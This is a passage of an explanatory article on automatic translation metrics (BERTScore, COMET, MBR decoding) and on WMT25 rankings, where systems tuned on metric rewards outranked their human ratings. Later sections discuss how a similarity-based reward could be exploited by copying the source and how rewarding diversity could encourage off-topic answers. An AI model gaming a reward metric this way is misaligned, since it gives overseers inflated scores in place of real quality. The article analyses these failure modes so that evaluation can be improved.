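| **departed** | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| **in** | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| **1980** | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

Precision, P, takes the highest similarity in each row and averages these values over the generated tokens. Recall, R, does the same for the columns, so it averages over the reference tokens. The usual score is their harmonic mean:

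F = 2PR / (P + R)

Here precision and recall are both (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.95 + 0.85)/4 = 0.90, so F is also 0.90. If the translation were only "Green departed" and the similarities stayed the same, precision would still be 0.90. But "in" and "1970" in the reference would have no good match, so recall would fall to (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.35 + 0.35)/4 = 0.625 and F to 0.74. Adding words with no good match in the reference would lower precision instead.

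A wrong year lowers the score very little. If an exact match with the reference "Green left in 1970" scores 0.95, the correct translation "Green departed in 1970" scores 0.925, and so does "Green left in 1980", which has the wrong year.

*BERTScore* recommends the F score for translation and a large version of the encoder RoBERTa for English text. No configuration clearly beat all the others, and the multilingual encoder gave less stable results for languages with little training data.

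### Learning from human ratings with COMET

BERTScore uses a fixed formula, but Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, trained a network to predict how people would rate a translation. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes the network's structure. A multilingual encoder embeds the tokens of the original text, the translation and the reference. A pooling layer combines the token embeddings into one vector per text, and a further network turns the vectors into a score. The training data are human-rated outputs from earlier translation competitions. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) describes a second version that leaves out the reference, used for what translation researchers call quality estimation.

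Rei and colleagues trained three models on different kinds of human judgment: direct ratings of quality, the amount of editing a translation needed, and scores based on marked errors. On the 2019 metrics test from WMT, the main yearly conference on machine translation, the models agreed with human judgments better than any earlier metric. Earlier work had also shown that metrics that compare embeddings directly, such as BERTScore, agree with human judgments more than BLEU and chrF do.

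COMET learns during training which differences matter to raters. But it can learn about a type of error only if that error occurs often enough in its training data and the encoder's embeddings preserve the information needed to detect it.

### Choosing the translation most like the others

Developers can also use a metric to choose a translation before any reference exists. A translation system usually produces the output it considers most probable, or an approximation found by a procedure called beam search. Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead samples many candidate translations and picks the one with the highest average score when the other samples serve as references:

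chosen translation = the h that maximizes (1/n) Σⱼ u(h, hⱼ)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the samples and u is the metric. The "risk" in the name is the expected loss from choosing a translation that differs from the true one, and the samples are used in place of the true translation.

Suppose translations A and B both give the right year, 1970, but in very different words. Translation C's wording is partway between theirs, but it gives the year as 1980. A metric that ignores years might score the similarity of A and B at 0.6, and that of C to each of them at 0.8. A and B then average 0.7 and C averages 0.8, so the method picks C, even though two of the three candidates have the right year. (The formula also compares each candidate with itself, which adds the same amount to every total.) If the metric subtracted 0.3 for a mismatched year, C would average 0.5 and A and B 0.55, so the method would pick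 a translation with the right year.

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this behavior to search for errors that metrics miss. They trained translation systems between German and English, sampled 100 translations of each of about 1,000 news sentences in each direction, and used different metrics to choose among them. Some translations chosen using COMET had the wrong number or a misspelled name, even though most of the samples had the correct one. One changed the year a musician left a band from 1970 to 1980.

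The table shows how well numbers in the chosen translations matched the source, and how well people's names matched the reference. The values are harmonic means of precision and recall, in percent. Valid changes such as "3 pm" to "15:00" count as mismatches, so even the human reference scores only about 93 on numbers.

| Translation chosen by | Numbers, German to English | Numbers, English to German | Names, German to English | Names, English to German |
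|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| COMET, 2020 version | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| COMET, 2021 version | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| COMET 2020, retrained | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

Amrhein and Sennrich checked the number mismatches by hand. About 4.5 percent of numbers were wrong when translations were chosen using BLEU or chrF++, compared with 7.2 percent using the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6 percent using the 2021 version.

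They then measured the 2020 version's sensitivity directly, by making small changes to a correct translation and recording how far its average score fell. Changes to numbers lowered it by 0.037 on average, changes to names by 0.068, and changes to ordinary nouns by 0.232. In the German-to-English test, replacing one digit lowered the score by 0.024 and replacing one letter in a noun lowered it by 0.270, even though a reader can usually work out the misspelled noun and has no way of noticing the wrong digit.

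The method could explain part of this, because COMET was not designed to use rough machine samples as references. With two human translations as references, its scores fell further for every kind of error, but errors in nouns still lowered them about five times as much as errors in numbers.

An earlier WMT test found that COMET usually preferred a correct translation to one with swapped numbers. The two results are compatible because, when translations differ in many ways at once, a preference for certain wording easily outweighs a small penalty for a wrong number. Frias found a similar effect with negation in sentence encoders.

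To fix this weakness, Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 translations with damaged numbers and names to COMET's 640,000 training examples, and lowered their ratings. This helped, as the last row of the table shows. When they lowered the ratings the most, COMET became more sensitive to several kinds of number and name errors than to the same errors in nouns, though not to replaced digits. It still trailed the better of the two word-overlap metrics in all four columns. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the encoder gives numbers and rare names very similar embeddings, which later training cannot easily undo.

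The retrained models' correlation with human ratings of whole translation systems differed from the original model's by at most 0.006. A developer who judged metrics only by that correlation would have missed both the weakness and the improvement.

These experiments covered one pair of languages and early versions of COMET. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) tested newer metrics by introducing errors into the reference without changing the translation. With a good metric, the score should fall when the reference contains the wrong name. The score instead rose in 27 percent of cases with XCOMET-XXL, a large recent relative of COMET, and in 23 percent with Google's MetricX-24. When a negation in the reference was reversed, the scores rose in 7 and 4 percent of cases, respectively. This suggests that names remain a weak point, but the test may be faulty. The chrF score rose by 43 points on average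 when names in the reference changed, which is hard to explain if nothing else changed.

### Automatic and human rankings in competition

Wrong numbers in a few sentences rarely decide which translation system is best. The larger danger is that developers tune their systems on the metrics that later rank them. The 2025 WMT competition tested this on a large scale by ranking the systems automatically and then having people rate many of them.

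*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes 60 systems, 36 of them from participating teams. Eleven teams used minimum Bayes risk decoding, and nine mentioned quality estimation separately. The automatic ranking, AutoRank, normally averaged five scores. Three came from the trained metrics XCOMET-XL, MetricX-24, and CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference translation. The other two came from GEMBA, a method of prompting a language model to rate translations, run once with GPT-4.1 and once with Command A. The organizers rescaled the average so that the best system got 1 and the worst got a score equal to the number of systems.

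One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, had been trained by reinforcement learning to maximize scores closely related to these. Its reward combined XCOMET-XXL, the larger version of XCOMET-XL, with GEMBA ratings from a different language model, DeepSeek V3. It came first in all 14 language pairs that the organizers ranked with trained metrics and judges. In the human evaluation of the same pairs, it shared first place in two (English to Italian and English to Korean), was at best second in five, and came lower in seven.

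The table compares Shy-hunyuan-MT with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which people rated best overall. All translations are from English. Shy-hunyuan-MT's AutoRank was 1.0 in every row. People rated translations from 0 to 100. A range of places means that their ratings do not reliably separate the systems. The human translation was ranked alongside the systems, except in Italian.

| Into | Gemini's AutoRank | People's rating, Gemini | People's rating, Shy-hunyuan-MT | Shy-hunyuan-MT's place |
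|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 4.4 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 1–4 |
| Czech | 3.4 | 88.7 | 87.1 | 2 |
| Russian | 4.4 | 83.4 | 80.2 | 2 |
| Estonian | 2.5 | 78.8 | 70.3 | 5–6 |
| Icelandic | 1.8 | 77.6 | 63.2 | 5 |
| Japanese | 2.5 | 85.8 | 79.9 | 8–12 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 5.8 | 60.6 | 3.2 | 11–16 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the metric-based reward may explain the discrepancy, and point to similar shifts for other systems that used metrics in training or selection. The system was still strong, winning ten language pairs in the category for small, openly released systems with only seven billion parameters. Without a version trained on a different reward, there is no way to tell how much of its quality came from the training and how much of its automatic score was inflated.

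The published results allow a rough before-and-after comparison for another system, CommandA-WMT. This is Cohere's language model Command A after further training on preferences, with minimum Bayes risk decoding and a reasoning step added. The organizers also tested the ordinary Command A, and people rated both systems on the 0 to 100 scale in six of the language pairs that used the trained metrics.

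| Language pair | AutoRank, ordinary | AutoRank, tuned | People, ordinary | People, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

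AutoRank scores improved in all six pairs, and people's ratings improved in four. The tuning therefore seems to have improved most translations, but by less than the AutoRank scores suggested. In Italian, the tuned model overtook Gemini and GPT-4.1 on AutoRank, but people still rated it about four points below both. The comparison between the tuned and ordinary models is imperfect because the organizers used one generic prompt for the ordinary model, while the team prepared its own version.

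The collapse in Egyptian Arabic probably has a different cause. Many systems wrote in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, instead of the Egyptian dialect. A multilingual encoder can compare texts across languages because it gives a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, so those embeddings may barely reflect which language or dialect the output is in. Kocmi and colleagues note that quality estimation metrics typically receive no information about the intended language. The GEMBA judges did receive it, but this was not enough to correct the ranking.

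Using metrics to choose translations did not always inflate a system's rank. Algharb, which used minimum Bayes risk decoding and quality estimation, had an AutoRank of 4.2 for English to Chinese, but people ranked it first. AutoRank also underrated some general language models. Claude 4 had an AutoRank of 8.7 for English to Russian, but people ranked it between third and fifth.

Human rankings are uncertain too. For English to Japanese, where Shy-hunyuan-MT lost so many places, the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.28. In Serbian, which uses both Cyrillic and Latin letters, some annotators marked every word in the wrong script as an error, and the resulting scores ranged from 10 to 90. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) finds that different rating methods produce inconsistent rankings. In the WMT ratings it examined, seven of eight systems fell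 into a single statistical group.

Even so, the organizers treat human judgment as the standard. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) had already warned that the automatic results might favor systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations, and said the human ranking would replace those results. But the organizers used AutoRank to choose which systems people would rate, usually about 18 per language pair, so a good system with a poor automatic score might never have been rated by a person.

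WMT (2026) announced that people would evaluate every system that year except obviously broken ones, unless there were far too many entries. It also said it would not publish a preliminary automatic ranking. The resulting paper is subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", according to the conference program in Machine Translate's *WMT26*.

### Similarity as a training reward

Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward came from a trained metric and a language-model judge. A plain similarity score would be easier to exploit. If a developer rewarded a translation system for the cosine similarity between the embeddings of its output and the original text, the system could earn a perfect score of 1 by copying the original, since identical texts have identical embeddings.

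Later versions of COMET avoid this mistake. Kocmi and colleagues tested CometKiwi, which scores a translation by comparing it only with the original text, on untranslated copies. The copies scored 0.23 on average, and human translations scored 0.55. When they replaced the first quarter of a human translation with the first quarter of the original, the score fell to 0.46, the same as when they deleted that quarter.

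Comparing the output with a human reference would remove the incentive to copy. The BERTScore paper already cites work on using the metric to train a summarization system. But errors in the matching would carry over to the reward. In the earlier example, "Green departed in 1970" and "Green left in 1980" both scored 0.925, so training would not favor the true sentence. If the false sentence scored slightly higher, GRPO's rescaling of rewards could enlarge the difference.

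More recent work on translation has favored rewards trained on human ratings. Direct Quality Optimization, described in the 2025 *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, uses a quality estimation model in place of human preferences. A multilingual translation system trained this way improved in all its languages, even when the developers applied the method to only some of them, and human evaluation confirmed the gains. Together with the results for CommandA-WMT, this suggests that training on a learned metric can improve translations, even if that metric then overstates the gain.

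### Measuring the variety of generated text

All these scores reward closeness to a reference or to other candidates, so they cannot show whether a language model keeps producing the same answer. A simple way to measure variety with embeddings is to average the cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs. A lower average means more variety.

The Vendi score, which Stein and colleagues used for generated images, turns the similarities into an effective number of different items. For n texts, the program puts their pairwise similarities into a table K with n rows and columns and divides every entry by n. It then calculates the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of K/n, which describe how the variation is spread over independent directions and always add up to 1. The score is

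Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where terms with λᵢ = 0 count as zero. The sum is the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is highest when they are all equal.

For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Identical texts have s = 1, so the eigenvalues are 1 and 0 and the score is 1. Texts with s = 0 have two eigenvalues of 0.5 and a score of 2. A similarity of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, and a score of

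exp(−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.38

The score depends on the similarities the encoder assigns. In Frias's tests, two opposite instructions had a similarity of 0.96, so the score would count them as 1.10 items. An instruction and a faithful rewrite of it had a similarity of 0.87, so they would count as 1.27. A model that rephrased one instruction could therefore appear more varied than a model that gave two contradictory ones.

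Off-topic answers raise the Vendi score because their embeddings are less similar, so a high score is not evidence of quality. A developer who wants varied but useful answers has to measure usefulness separately. Rewarding the score in training without that check would encourage irrelevant answers.

Some evaluators still measure variety without embeddings. The organizers of WMT 2025 wanted human raters to focus on texts that the systems had translated differently, since comparing near-identical translations does little to show which system is better. They chose these texts by the average chrF similarity between pairs of translations. chrF's sensitivity to wording is less of a problem here because it picks up a changed name or digit, although it also counts harmless rephrasing as variety.

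### Where language-model judges have taken over

Language models that read both texts can, in principle, check a date or a name directly, and they have replaced embedding models for some of this scoring. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes generating a pool of candidate translations for each text, having language models compare them in pairs, and choosing the one with the most votes. Minimum Bayes risk decoding also compares each candidate with the others, but it measures how similar two translations are, whereas the language models judge which is better. On the 2025 test data, this pairwise method worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately and taking the highest score.

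Judges have not replaced trained metrics for every task. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that large language models were strong at ranking whole systems, but reference-based metrics were better at scoring individual passages. A developer comparing two systems might therefore use a judge, while one filtering single translations may still be better off with a COMET-style metric. The subtitle of the corresponding 2026 paper, "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", suggests that the best evaluator need not be very large.

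The two kinds of score, from judges and from trained metrics, often disagree. Kocmi and colleagues used each of AutoRank's five scores to rank the systems' translations of each paragraph, then divided each ranking into tenths. For 24 percent of the translations, the highest and lowest placements were at least six tenths apart. Every pair of scores differed on some paragraphs, including pairs of the same kind.

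A judge's scores also depend on how well it handles the language. Command A, which its developers had not optimized for Icelandic, rated the human translations into Icelandic 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. Human raters ranked those translations first, ten points ahead of the best system. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organizers used only chrF++, because nobody had established that judges or trained metrics work for these languages. For Bhojpuri, chrF++ ranked Gemini first, as human raters did. For Maasai, it ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first and Gemini well behind. Human raters preferred Gemini, though they scored every Maasai translation below 10 out of 100.

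References are becoming less dependable as translation systems improve. According to Kim and colleagues, the best system beat the human reference in all three WMT language pairs that experts checked for errors in 2024. In 2025, human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. For the 2026 evaluation task, WMT planned to provide references for only some language pairs, and to make them by correcting machine translations or selecting them automatically. BERTScore and the standard version of COMET cannot be used in the ordinary way without a reference.

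Outside translation, BERTScore remains convenient because it needs no training data for the task. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025), for instance, uses it to compare generated text about air quality during the Los Angeles wildfires with reference texts. In such a report, a wrong pollution reading matters more than unusual wording, so the numbers are worth checking separately.
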